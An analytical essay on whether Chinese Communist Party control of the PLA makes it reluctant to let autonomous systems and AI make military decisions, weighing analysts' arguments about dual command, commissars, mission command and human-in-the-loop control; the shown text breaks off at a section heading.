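# The argument that Communist Party control makes the Chinese military reluctant to let machines decide

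## The Party's army and what it means to let a machine decide

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. Its commanders share authority with political officers, and the Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party organ chaired by Xi Jinping, leads it. Since 2017 Xi has also wanted the PLA to rebuild itself around artificial intelligence (AI). Some analysts think this aim conflicts with the Party's attachment to central command. Their argument, the Party-control argument, is that the Party will be reluctant to hand decisions to autonomous systems, meaning machines that select and carry out actions within set limits without a person approving each one. The rival substitution argument is that Party leaders distrust their officers' judgment and will therefore use machines to replace it.

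### How the Party commands the PLA

Under the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020), the armed forces "belong to the people" (Article 20) but "shall be led by the Communist Party of China" (Article 21). Article 22 lists support for the Party's leadership among the PLA's missions, ahead of the defense of Chinese territory. The Party's 2022 constitution, available in English from China Daily (2023), is blunter and commits the Party to "absolute leadership" over the PLA.

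The principle is older than the People's Republic. Major Yuhan Lim of the Singapore Army traces it to a 1929 Party conference at Gutian in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026). Its usual wording comes from a speech of November 1938, in which Mao told his colleagues that "the Party commands the gun" and that the reverse must never happen (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, 1938). He was talking about a country of warlords, where a faction needed guns to have power. He also warned Communists never to fight for personal military power, citing Zhang Guotao, a Party leader who had split with him, as the example to avoid. So the slogan is meant to prevent both the army escaping Party control and a general taking personal control of part of it. Xi repeated Mao's sentence at the PLA's ninetieth anniversary in 2017, according to The Strategist's *How China commands its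 'people's army'* (2023).

The CMC is technically two commissions with the same members. The Party's Central Committee forms one, and the state legislature votes in the other four to six months later. Holly Snape points out in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the state constitution has put the chairman in charge of the commission since 1982, but the Party's constitution did not mention this rule until 2017. Before then, if a crisis had come between the two votes, officers might have had to choose between two chairmen.

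That rule is the chairman responsibility system, under which final authority over the armed forces rests with the chairman personally. It had weakened under Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. In *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, James Mulvenon (2022) recalled that the system in that period was mocked as the "vice-chairman responsibility system". Xi has since added procedures to the rule. The CMC's internal work rules are not public, but Snape cites a Chinese journal's account of them. According to that account, the chairman must approve troop operations and command, senior appointments and the development or import of major weapons, and must sign every document issued in the commission's name. If the account is right, developing or importing a major autonomous weapon would need Xi's approval long before anyone had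 to decide who or what may fire it.

Other rules require lower Party organizations to request instructions and report on how they carried them out, and inspection teams check that they comply. Snape acknowledges that outsiders may not know whether these arrangements work as Xi intends. In January 2026 the PLA's newspaper accused a CMC vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and another member, Liu Zhenli, of "seriously trampling on and harming" the system. Their fall shrank the commission further.

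The CMC sends combat orders to five theater commands, each responsible for a region, which pass them to the troops. China Daily's *Strengthen the Armed Forces Through Reform* (2021), an English text of Xi's plans, describes this "CMC-theater command-troops" line and a separate administrative line that runs through the services.

From the regiment upward, each Chinese military unit has a party committee, a group of leading Party members that decides the unit's major questions collectively, and a standing committee of five or six people that handles them from day to day. Two officers of equal rank, the military commander and the political commissar, lead the unit together, an arrangement called dual command. The commissar is the Party's officer in the unit and usually serves as the committee's secretary, with the commander as deputy. Once the committee has decided, the commander carries out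 the military part and the commissar the political part, which covers Party policy, discipline and political education. Battalions and companies also have political officers, under other titles, and the Party constitution calls for a Party organization in any company with three or more full Party members.

Commissars are soldiers and also monitor commanders. In March 1988, during a clash with Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain and directed the fight. A commissar also informs the commander's superior about how the commander is doing, which gives the commander a reason to stay on good terms with the commissar. Lim notes that some scholars think the commissar has always been the junior partner in practice, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees, but he calls the evidence uncertain.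 T2COM (2025), a US Army command, contrasts this arrangement with American practice, which relies more on the responsibility of a single commander.

Article 17 of the Party constitution bars any member, however senior, from deciding a major issue alone, except in an emergency, when a member may do so but must report to the Party organization immediately afterwards. The exception matters for machines because it allows action before Party scrutiny. Lim describes the same power for PLA commanders and adds that "emergency" is not very clearly defined. How often officers dare to use this power, and whether the structure as a whole slows decisions or pushes them upward, is disputed.

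### Intelligentization

Intelligentization is the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces around AI. It follows mechanization, which brought engines, armor and aircraft, and informatization, which brought sensors and networks. Xi made it a goal in his report to the 19th Party Congress on October 18, 2017, calling on the PLA to "speed up development of intelligent military", in the English text hosted by the USC US-China Institute. In a 2019 white paper, the government described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". Janes reports that the economic plan for 2026–30, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, gives the transition priority, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* lists unmanned and intelligent warfare among the items new to such plans under Xi. Masafumi Iida surveyed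 Chinese military articles, mostly from 2018 to 2020, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. He found that PLA authors broadly agreed that machines would move to the front while people withdrew to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns, but disagreed about how much of the commanding people would keep.

### Four decisions a machine could take

To delegate is to give a person or machine the authority to choose an action and take it without asking again. Armies constantly delegate to people, since no general can approve every shot. Software "decides" only in the sense that its output takes effect without a person first accepting it; it does not deliberate or intend anything. At least four kinds of decision could be delegated to software in this way.

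One decision a military can leave to a machine is whether to fire on a target that a weapon has found. For example, when a destroyer's radar detects a low-flying incoming missile, a defensive gun can open fire before anyone aboard gives an order. The machine chooses when to shoot and at what, within limits that someone set when switching it on.

Staff work is further removed from firing a weapon. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options while a person makes the choice. For a landing on a defended coast, for example, a program might compare beaches, tides, fuel and enemy positions, then present three plans with one ranked first. The general still formally makes the decision, but with only an hour and only those three plans to consider, has lost some of the choice. How much depends on whether the staff can review the plans the program rejected.

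Software could also give orders that a commander would normally give. Suppose satellite pictures show enemy ships leaving port, and software in a theater headquarters immediately switches a missile brigade's target from the port to the ships. The brigade begins to move before the commander learns of the order from a screen. Here the software is part of the chain of command, and people below it obey it.

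The most serious decision is whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons. The clearest example of letting a machine make it would be a warning network connected to missile silos that launched a nuclear response to reported incoming warheads without an order from the leadership.

PLA authors have drawn similar lines, though by level of command. In 2019 Yuan Yun and colleagues, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, proposed in the army's newspaper that AI systems should receive command authority in tactical actions such as air defense, missile defense and network defense, where human reactions are too slow. At the level of a campaign, they thought AI could take over some of the work of planning operations, assigning duties, selecting targets and allocating resources. At the strategic level, they wanted people to keep control of command appointments, when fighting starts and stops, and weapons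 that cause mass casualties. Iida, who reports their article, also cites Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University, who went further and thought that advances in neural networks might let AI make strategic decisions without human involvement. These are newspaper opinions, not regulations, but they show that "the PLA will not let machines decide" is too broad a claim to test.

Party control also matters more to some of the four choices than to others. When a missile is seconds from a ship, there is no time for a committee to meet, so a gun that fires by itself replaces a sailor's reflex and leaves the commissar's role largely unchanged. Software that issues orders to brigades does the work of the commander, the commissar and the committee. Someone could fully accept the Party-control argument about such software and still find it almost irrelevant to the gun.

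### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Writers on autonomous weapons describe the human as in, on or out of the loop, and an example shows the difference. A headquarters sends twenty armed drones to search an area of sea for enemy missile boats. Each carries a camera, a radar and software that compares any vessel it finds with a library of known types.

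With a human in the loop, a drone that finds a likely boat sends back a picture and waits for an officer to approve or refuse the attack. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone cannot fire because it cannot receive approval.

With a human on the loop, the drone reports that it will attack in thirty seconds and does so unless the officer stops it. The officer may have little time to judge each report. If each of the twenty drones reports a vessel every two minutes, the officer receives ten reports a minute and has six seconds for each. If the link fails, the drone either holds fire or carries on, depending on a setting that someone chose beforehand.

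With the human out of the loop, the officer picks the area, the hours and the type of boat, then launches the drones, which search for matching boats and strike them on their own. The officer still makes a decision, but makes it earlier and about a type of boat, without having seen any of the boats.

The same drones can fall into more than one of these categories at once. They may steer and divide up the search area unsupervised but still wait for permission to fire. So the useful question about any weapon is which steps of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, need a person's approval.

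### A person in the loop, or the Party

None of the three positions refers to the Party, though human control and Party control are easy to confuse. Suppose a lieutenant looks carefully at each picture before approving a drone's shot, but has sent the drones beyond the area the theater command allowed. Nobody has requested instructions, and the commissar doesn't know. Humans have full control over the firing, but Party control has failed in exactly the way the chairman responsibility system exists to prevent.

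Suppose instead that Xi has approved the operation, a party committee has voted on the area, the hours and the list of targets, and engineers have written those limits into the software. Once the drones leave, no person approves any strike. Yet the Party has settled everything it would normally settle, and there is no lieutenant to improvise, so it may see this as the tighter form of control. The weakness lies in situations the committee did not foresee. If the software mistakes a neutral country's patrol ship for a missile boat and attacks it, the result is a diplomatic crisis that no Party body chose and that a cautious officer with a live picture might have prevented.

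A PLA author who writes that humans must make the final decision may be thinking of unreliable software or the laws of war, so the statement alone supports the Party-control argument only weakly. The support is stronger if the author wants a person there because the Party's authority reaches the weapon through that person. A weapon that fires without approval does not show that the Party has loosened its control unless we also know who set the weapon's limits, who can change them and who receives the report. Yuan and colleagues made an exception for cases that are highly sensitive politically, writing that people should command these directly even in tactical combat. That fits a Party anxious about control, though most governments would probably want the same.

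Under the emergency rule, an officer who acts alone must report at once and can then face the committee, the inspectors and, if the action goes badly, the end of a career. A drone can transmit a complete record, perhaps a more accurate one than an officer would write, but the Party cannot discipline a drone and would have to discipline whoever launched it or approved its limits. The people who approved its limits may include the party committee itself.

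## The argument, its versions and the people who make it

The Party-control argument grows out of the difficulty of punishing a machine and has three premises.

1. The Party's hold on the PLA depends on people making or approving decisions, because the Party has placed those people and can supervise and punish them.
2. When the PLA delegates a decision to a machine, it removes such a person from the point of decision.
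3. The Party's leaders value their hold on the PLA more than the speed that delegation would bring.

If all three claims are true, the PLA will keep people and Party authorities more closely involved in decisions than a military without party control would.

The argument is a reconstruction. The analysts who come closest to making it each defend only part of it, and none argues outright that the PLA will control its machines more tightly than other militaries do.

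The first premise is a fair account of how the Party controls the PLA today, since commissars, party committees and inspection teams all supervise people. But the Party might still find other ways to do it. If Xi has to approve every major weapon before the PLA develops or imports it, he has some control over the weapon as well as the officer who uses it. The second premise is plainly true of a drone that attacks without human approval, but much less true of planning software, since a general still has to accept the plan.

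The third is a claim about a trade-off between control and speed, and the delay from keeping a person involved matters much more in some decisions than in others. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 680 meters a second. If a ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometers away, the crew has about 37 seconds, and an officer who needs 20 seconds to approve the defensive shot uses up more than half of them. A fuel depot doesn't move, so the same officer could consult the whole party committee before bombing it without the delay mattering. Leaders could put control first at the depot and speed first on the ship without contradicting themselves.

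### Tighter than whom?

The conclusion compares the PLA with other militaries, which makes it harder to test than it looks. Every military keeps people in some decisions, so finding human control in the PLA does not confirm that it is more reluctant than others to let machines decide.

Roughly, a military delegates a decision when

V > R + L + P

Here V is the value of the speed a military gains, R is the harm it expects from the machine's errors, L is the weight of legal and ethical objections, and P is the political harm from the leadership's loss of control. According to the Party-control argument, P is large for the PLA and close to zero for a force such as the US Navy. If the other terms are equal, the PLA will delegate later than the US Navy.

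They may not be equal. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that R is 3 for both militaries, L is 4 for the Americans and 1 for the Chinese, and P is 0 for the Americans and 2 for the Chinese. The total is 7 for the Americans and 6 for the Chinese, so the PLA would delegate sooner, even though Party control gave it a reason to hold back.

Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, wrote the report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. She described the US military as relatively cautious about autonomous systems because of legal and ethical concerns. She thought the PLA might face fewer such constraints, or different ones, but allowed that PLA writers might not have discussed them much yet.

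It matters what the PLA is compared with. The argument may well be right about how a PLA without the Party would behave, but nobody can observe one. Foreign militaries can be observed, but they differ from the PLA in law, wealth, combat experience and much else. Evidence from inside the PLA may be more useful. If officers kept a person in charge of reliable software where a mistake would embarrass the leadership, but removed the person from equally reliable software where it would not, the reason would probably be political.

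### Unwilling, too slow or waiting

Suppose that in an exercise the PLA uses software that can assign missiles to moving ships in five seconds, but the missiles launch ten minutes later. An observer could explain the delay in three ways.

The PLA may not want to delegate, in which case its headquarters would insist on approving every target even if the software never made a mistake. Or it may want to use fast AI but be unable to exploit the speed, because under dual command the commander and the commissar must take time to agree before firing. A third possibility is that the PLA will delegate once it trusts the machine, and officers are checking each assignment by hand only until engineers finish their tests.

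These claims lead to different expectations, though people often treat them as one. Better software will eventually remove the delay if the PLA is waiting for a machine it can trust, but will not shorten it if the PLA is unwilling to let machines decide. If dual command is the obstacle, the PLA could spend heavily on AI and gain little from it until it changed how its headquarters work. Dual command could slow the PLA whether it is unwilling or waiting. Unwillingness and waiting are harder to combine, because an army that is only waiting has no permanent objection.

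Trust can also mean more than one thing. An engineer may trust software that picks the right ship 99 times in 100. A Party leader may care more that the missiles stop when Beijing orders them to, and that no officer can secretly widen their limits. Any army might wait for reliable software, but the claim that the Chinese military is waiting for software the Party can control from above is a milder version of the Party-control argument.

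### One habit of command, two predictions

Kania published an earlier version of her analysis in The Strategy Bridge in June 2017, in an article whose Chinese title begins with *数字化* ("digitalization"). She wrote that the PLA concentrated authority at high levels and was reluctant to pass decisions down. Information technology had made this worse by letting a senior commander bypass intermediate headquarters and direct a single unit or weapon, a practice known as skip-echelon command. Kania thought the practice could be a symptom of distrust.

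In June she made the substitution argument, which predicts the opposite of the Party-control argument. She thought these habits could make the PLA less concerned about keeping humans in the loop, because AI offered a way around its personnel problems. In the long term, she thought, leaders who preferred central control and "scientific" command might rely on AI more than on human judgment. The article does not suggest that the same leaders might hesitate to trust AI.

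By November, Kania had added that possibility in *Battlefield Singularity*, which repeats most of the June passage. She wrote that the reluctance to delegate downward could also make the leadership reluctant to "delegate" to AI and risk losing control. She also thought that the PLA's status as a Party army could complicate its use of AI if anyone saw the technology as a challenge to the Party's authority. She gave the civilian example of Tencent, a Chinese company that had recently shut down two chatbots, one developed by Turing Robot and the other by Microsoft, after they criticized the Party.

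The chatbots are weak evidence about weapons. A company, rather than the military, switched them off because they produced forbidden opinions in public, which targeting software has no reason to do. Still, the episode shows that unpredictable software can become a political problem in China even when it harms nobody.

Kania's two predictions both start from the PLA's centralized command, so proving that command is centralized does not settle which is right. That depends on how the leaders think of the machine. If they see it as another subordinate, they may treat it as warily as they treat a colonel. If they see it as an instrument, then using it is a way of deciding for themselves, and they would rather do without the colonel.

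Kania wrote that either result was possible, but she leaned toward expecting fewer restraints. In her summary she wrote that the PLA, though probably concerned about controllability, could prove less averse than the United States to taking humans out of the loop. Part of her reason was that PLA strategists saw the 2016 victory of the AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol as a sign that AI could handle the kind of planning that war requires. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought. People would then move from being in the loop to being on it, as supervisors.

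If those strategists are right, speed will keep becoming more valuable, and a Party that ranks control above it will be at a growing disadvantage. But they did not speak for the whole PLA. Kania noted that the PLA seemed to have no formal strategy for AI, and that technical and operational officers might differ in how well they understood the technology and how enthusiastic they were about it.

### Control as an unsolved problem

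Mark Metcalf of the University of Virginia came closer than Kania to saying that Party control rules out autonomous weapons, at least for now. His argument in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022) starts from the way the PLA teaches ethics. The PLA treats ethics as a political subject based on Marxism and Xi's thought, in which good conduct means following the Party's guidance. A 2017 Party slogan reads "Follow the Party! Fight to win! Forge exemplary conduct!"

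That helps explain why giving up control of a weapon might trouble a PLA officer for more than technical reasons. If the Party's guidance is the source of right conduct, an officer who lets a machine choose a target has put that choice outside that guidance. Metcalf argues that the operator of a lethal autonomous weapon must at some point "relinquish" control to the software, which he calls unacceptable in current PLA doctrine. In his view, the PLA's main difficulty is to benefit from autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands.

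Metcalf cites no doctrinal text for "unacceptable". He also writes that the PLA has no public official policy on the ethics of military AI, and that only a handful of somewhat authoritative sources exist. He therefore has to infer views from these sources indirectly. For example, a PLA researcher who worries about accountability may summarize Western scholars with the same concern, because recommending a policy is the Party's prerogative.

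One of his examples is a 2020 article in the army's newspaper, in which Wu and Qiao warned that when a smart weapon malfunctions, responsibility spreads across its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. This is a serious problem for a Party that controls officers by holding them to account. It could punish all five groups, but most of them would have had little power to prevent the accident. However, Wu and Qiao presented the problem as one of war ethics, and armies without commissars face it too.

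The newspaper also printed a debate between Liang and Hong in 2021. Liang expected unmanned systems to take over nearly all combat. Hong replied that humans must keep the "right to fire", citing civilian deaths from American drone strikes and the law of war. That year Zhang and Yang, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, argued that the best weapon system combined human judgment with automation. They cited only works from outside China. Metcalf finds their position consistent with the PLA's belief that it fights best under the Party's direct control. It is, but it also fits what many foreign officers think, so it cannot show that the Party is the reason.

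Metcalf points out the biggest gap in his evidence, which is that none of the sources he discusses on military AI ethics raised Party considerations. He suggests that the Party's role may be implicit. This is possible, since an author who avoids recommending policy would also avoid telling the Party what its interests require. However, his own account of PLA ethics shows that writers on the subject usually mention the Party constantly, even when every reader knows it is in charge. Its absence from the AI sources makes it at least as likely that these writers were thinking about accidents and law.

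Metcalf does not expect the reluctance to last. He predicts that in the near term the PLA will use AI to improve existing capabilities without fielding fully autonomous systems. But he thinks it is "undoubtedly" researching autonomous weapons, and he would be surprised if it did not add them once it had solved the problem of control to its own satisfaction, whatever China says in public. His line about doctrine describes the PLA in 2022, and quoting it alone wrongly suggests that he thinks the reluctance is permanent.

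Metcalf does not say what would count as a solution. He writes of "strict Party control of weapons systems" but also of the practical problem of controlling something that is autonomous by definition. A reliable kill switch might solve the practical problem, but it would satisfy the Party only if the right person held it.

Iida also described a firmly entrenched view that humans should have the final say at high levels of command, but he did not trace it to the Party. He noted that PLA authors had not settled on one term for decisions that people and machines make together.

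The reasons he reports are mostly about competence. Wang Ronghui, of the army's armored forces academy, wanted humans at the center because he thought machines could not surpass human creativity and flexibility. Dong Jianmin, writing in a Chinese defense newspaper, argued that the vertical chain from high command to field units would stop being viable, because commanders relying on their own judgment would react too late. He proposed that people and machines decide together. Dong was concerned with speed, but if he is right, the Party has a problem, because its orders reach the troops through that chain.

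Iida surveys this debate and does not himself support the Party-control argument. He also cites a simpler explanation for the PLA's caution from another Japanese scholar, Asano Ryo, who distinguished between proactive theorists in the PLA and more cautious practitioners. Those who would have to fight beside the machines may be more careful than those who write about them, as they might be in any army.

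### Enthusiasm and a slow chain of command

Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues (2024) published five essays on AI and security in *Defense Dossier*, a publication of the American Foreign Policy Council. Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served two tours as a military attaché in China, wrote the one on the PLA. He writes that many of its strategists and senior leaders seem to believe or even hope that AI will help them decide better and faster, and he does not describe the PLA as reluctant to use it. He notes that about a third of the articles in a 2024 issue of *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading strategy journal, were about AI-controlled kill chains.

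Wortzel sees dual command as the obstacle. PLA commanders fear acting before the commissar approves, and because the two share responsibility, a disagreement can slow a decision or paralyze the leadership. AI systems increasingly require quick, decentralized responses, so Wortzel thinks the arrangement may become more of a problem as the technology improves. He bases his account of the commissars' effect on his own March 2024 paper about mission command, a style in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it.

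Wortzel also draws on Chen Yanbiao, whose 2020 book belongs to a PLA series on warfare. Chen called PLA forces "somewhat backward" compared with those of the United States, especially in networked command systems. By his account, senior leaders in a 1948 campaign did not fully grasp how the fighting worked, while their subordinates knew to charge toward the gunfire. Wortzel thinks a similar gap between leaders and the battlefield persists. This supports his general point that the PLA finds modern command difficult, but it is not evidence about commissars, because poor networks and commanders who misunderstand the battlefield would cause delays even without political officers.

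Wortzel sees a different pattern for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Below the nuclear level, Wortzel finds PLA authors pushing aggressively for autonomous systems and AI-enabled kill chains. He worries that in a crisis an adversary could misread which Chinese decisions people had made and which machines had made. He also thinks the promise in Peru "rings hollow", because it did not cover conventional war and because choosing strategic targets already depends heavily on data that AI has sorted.

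The Peru statement shows that China's leader accepts human control over nuclear use. A Party that cared most about its gravest decisions might well do so, but Biden affirmed the same principle, and the American armed forces have no commissars. The statement therefore doesn't show that Party rule makes China's leader accept the principle more firmly than an American president does.

Wortzel's argument about dual command can also support the opposite conclusion. If a commander and a commissar take ten minutes to agree, a leader in a hurry has a motive to let software choose, as the substitution argument would suggest.

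Kania has since become more skeptical of the idea that the PLA cannot adapt. In *Command Confrontation* (2025), a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies about what NATO should learn from Chinese command systems, she argued that the scale of the PLA's command reorganization and development of advanced systems challenges claims that it is inflexible. The PLA had set up joint command centers, trained commanders against specialized opposing forces and run contests between AI systems in wargames. Its researchers had also proposed command systems that use several AI agents at once.

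She judged the PLA "relatively pragmatic" about human control compared with the debates in the US and NATO militaries. It sought operational advantage and did not treat traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement. PLA leaders still valued people. In 2016 Liu Guozhi, who ran the CMC's science and technology commission, predicted that the highest form of future intelligence would combine human and machine intelligence. PLA commentators have also warned that algorithms might feed a commander an ever narrower selection of information until he is trapped in a "cocoon".

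Kania attributes none of this to Party control, and her 2025 paper does not repeat the 2017 warning that the leadership might be reluctant to delegate to AI. She may not have changed her mind, since she was writing for NATO about networks and command systems and had little reason to discuss commissars. But the paper is not evidence that she still makes the Party-control argument.

Kania's disagreement with Wortzel is also narrower than it seems. Her evidence concerns the new structures and systems, and his concerns brigade commanders' habit of waiting for the commissar before acting. An army can build new command centers, train its officers harder and buy better software without ending that habit. Neither Kania nor Wortzel measured how long a commander and a commissar take to agree.

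## Does Party control keep decisions at the top?

PLA rules do not always require a commander and a commissar to agree before acting, so the time they take to agree matters only in some cases. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), by analysts at the US Army's T2COM, describes how a PLA brigade approves a plan. The staff drafts it, the party committee reviews it, the political commissar approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. In an American brigade, the staff drafts the plan and the commander approves it. The PLA committee also votes on every major decision, and both the commander and the commissar must treat the vote as final.

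### Forty minutes to hit a bridge

Suppose a PLA brigade has landed on a defended coast. At 14:00 one of its drones finds enemy engineers building a floating bridge that tanks will be able to cross at 14:40. The brigade's rocket crews could destroy the bridge, but they have orders to bombard a port that evening and do not have enough rockets for both.

If the committee had approved a plan before the landing for the artillery to hit any bridge within range, it would not need to vote again, and the officer in charge of the launchers could fire. Giving up the attack on the port is a bigger change, and a cautious commander would probably call it a major decision. Suppose the staff needs 15 minutes to work out the new plan, the committee's leading members need 10 to gather, and they talk for 10 more before voting. The commander and the commissar approve the plan at 14:35, which leaves five minutes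 to aim and fire. A slightly longer discussion or a jammed radio would let the tanks cross.

The commander could also declare an emergency and fire as soon as the staff finished, at 14:15. The committee would review his decision afterwards. T2COM's analysts write that the political officer may act alone in the same way.

So the formal rules let a commander act quickly, but the review afterward may discourage him from doing so. If he waits for the vote and the tanks cross, the whole committee shares the blame. But if he fires alone and kills refugees on the bridge, he must explain to the committee, whose secretary is usually the commissar, why he thought it was an emergency. Even a commander who expects to be right nine times in ten may prefer to wait if a mistake would end his career and losing the bridge would not.

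Sources disagree on how much a political officer, or commissar, can harm a commander. According to T2COM, the political officer does not contribute directly to the commander's evaluation, but reports to the next political officer up on the commander's loyalty. The committee and the political officer also approve the promotions that a commander recommends. Larry Wortzel's paper on mission command goes further, saying that the commissar controls promotions and awards and keeps the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. Neither source gives figures for how often officers use the emergency rule or what happens to those who do, which would be the best evidence of whether officers fear using it.

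The CMC has at least tried to reassure officers. On January 1, 2019, it issued guidance distinguishing those who deliberately break regulations from those who make honest mistakes while taking the initiative. It suggested that honest mistakes should not affect an officer's promotions and assignments. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who studies the PLA through its own newspapers, told a US congressional commission in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (2019) that the guidance could speed the growth of a competent officer corps if the PLA applied it fairly. The guidance suggests that PLA leaders thought fear of punishment was holding officers back. It doesn't show that officers feared the Party in particular, since officers in any army can lose a promotion by making a mistake.

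### Why mission command looks foreign

Mission command leaves the method to subordinates, so under it the commander on the beach would not need to declare an emergency. If his superiors had ordered him to keep enemy tanks away from the landing until midnight and explained why, he would know that the bridge mattered more than the port. The German army wrote this approach into its drill regulations in 1888, after reformers such as Helmuth von Moltke had seen that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff.

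Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, argues that mission command seems "anathema" to the political culture of the Party and the PLA. The Party gives strict guidance from the top on all military affairs and does not tolerate deviation. Units hold study groups that isolate anyone who does not adopt the Party's view, and further sessions in which members criticize those who resist and confess their own practical and ideological mistakes. Wortzel also quotes a 2013 speech in which Xi told political commissars to raise the PLA's scientific and technological level but did not urge anyone to use initiative in operations. Wortzel concludes that Xi welcomes innovation in weapons and research, but would rather have automated decision-making in operations than officers who interpret their orders.

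Most of this argument is an inference from political habits to battlefield behavior. A soldier who never questions the Party line on Taiwan might still choose for himself which side of a hill to attack. Wortzel's own comparisons suggest that indoctrination alone does not rule out mission command. Hitler apparently resented the German tradition of mission command because he thought it weakened his absolute control. His regime placed propaganda companies in army units, but they apparently did not interfere with commanders' operational authority.

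The Soviet case is closer to the Chinese one. In the early Red Army, a commissar supervised each commander and had to approve his operational orders, because the Communists distrusted officers who had served the tsar. By the end of the Second World War, Soviet political officers mostly handled propaganda and morale. Wortzel thinks PLA commissars still work much as the early Soviet ones did. If so, the PLA is distinguished more by its political officers' share in command than by its political education.

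### Four officers and their quotations

PLA officers discuss mission command openly. In 2022 Huang Changjian, Shi Fuxiang, Liu Xiaoliang and Wang Fei published an article about it in *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, which advises the CMC. Huang was a colonel on the staff of a group army, a formation of several brigades, and the other three worked at military colleges.

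According to Wortzel's summary of the article, the four officers traced mission command through a century of US Army manuals, beginning with 1905 regulations that told leaders not to prescribe how subordinates carried out orders. They admired a 2003 manual that illustrated the idea with 12 battles, from Arbela in 331 BC to Buna in 1942. They argued that Western armies benefit from the spirit and initiative of their junior leaders, and that a clear statement of the commander's intent should help subordinates be flexible and creative. They implied, but did not say directly, that the PLA should study mission command and perhaps adopt it.

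They supported this by citing Communist thinkers and leaders. They cited Friedrich Engels's claim that people's will and bravery, rather than weapons, win wars, and a passage in which Mao describes war as a contest between two commanders that the one with better judgment wins. They presented a subordinate's weighing of his own initiative as an example of Marxist dialectical reasoning, and cited Xi's calls for leaders to use initiative and encourage it in others.

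Wortzel thinks the quotations protected the officers from criticism for praising a Western method. That is plausible, but PLA authors quote Mao and Xi on almost everything, including subjects that carry no political risk. The quotations also show that an officer who wants more initiative can find support for it in Mao and Xi. A junior officer might still wonder whether Xi's praise of initiative would protect him if he took the initiative and failed.

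Other PLA texts agree with the four officers. Dong Wei wrote in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, in 2021 that superiors should define the aim, the concept and the tasks, while subordinates decide independently how to carry them out, because forces now fight spread out over a wide area. A 2015 manual on mobile ground operations from the PLA's National Defense University tells commanders to be flexible about where and how they attack, but it does not discuss mission command or political commissars.

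Wortzel therefore warns that publishing the 2022 article did not make mission command official. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, the German research institute SWP treats mission command as already part of military doctrine, and sees Xi's centralization and insistence on Party discipline as obstacles to it. Wortzel's more cautious reading fits better with *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ...*, a 2026 study of Chinese military writings by Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They found PLA researchers still arguing for mission command as a way to make faster decisions that enemy attacks could not easily disrupt. They expect the PLA to adopt it unevenly and incompletely because Beijing strongly prefers centralized command.

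### The five incapables

The PLA's own complaints about its officers suggest another reason to keep decisions at the top. In October 2015 *PLA Daily* reported that some commanders, once away from their staff offices, could not do five things:

- judge the situation
- understand what higher authorities intended
- make operational decisions
- deploy troops
- deal with unexpected situations

The list became a slogan, the "five incapables". Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard professor who counted such phrases for Blasko, found it in 163 *PLA Daily* articles by the end of 2018, or about 41 a year. It appeared more often per year than any of the four other slogans they tracked about the PLA's weaknesses. In the summer of 2018 the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, trained senior officers to overcome the problem.

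These numbers show how much the leadership worried, but not how many officers were incapable. The slogan refers only to "some" commanders, though Blasko thinks its frequent use means the problem was widespread. But once the leadership rewarded units for finding faults, some units repeatedly reported the same ones to impress their superiors, a practice the PLA was calling the "problem show" by 2015.

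The list is ambiguous evidence about Party control because all five items describe a lack of skill. An officer who cannot judge a situation will decide badly with or without a commissar watching. Most of the explanations Blasko collected from the Chinese military press are also practical. In 2009 Zhang Youxia, then a regional commander, said that the PLA had not fought for many years while other armies had, and that the gap was growing. A battalion commander whose unit lost a 2018 exercise while using the PLA's newest tanks admitted that his officers had studied only the capabilities of older tanks.

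Reorganization made things worse. New combined-arms battalions put up to ten kinds of troops, such as infantry, artillery and air defense, under one officer, who often had no formal training in most of them. Battalion commanders also received staff officers for the first time and did not know how to use them, so some still tried to do everything themselves, which *PLA Daily* called a "one-man show". Such commanders centralize decisions out of habit, not because of Party control.

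Party control could still be part of the cause, because officers who rarely decide alone get little practice at deciding. The phrase "once away from their staff offices" fits this explanation, since it describes people who can manage with an organization around them but struggle without one. It fits inexperience equally well. The articles blame training and equipment rather than commissars, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because *PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's army and its writers could hardly blame the Party.

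The leadership does doubt its officers' loyalty as well as their skill. Another slogan, the "three whethers", refers to whether the armed forces can always uphold the Party's absolute leadership, whether they can win when needed, and whether commanders are competent. Johnston found it in only 27 articles, though the number had grown each year since 2014. At least in public, the PLA complained about incompetence far more often than it questioned loyalty.

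The second item on the list also complicates the claim that the Party wants officers only to obey. An officer who must understand his superiors' intentions and deal with the unexpected needs the same skills as an officer under mission command. If the leadership wanted only obedience, it would have less reason to complain that officers lacked these skills.

### Centralization without commissars

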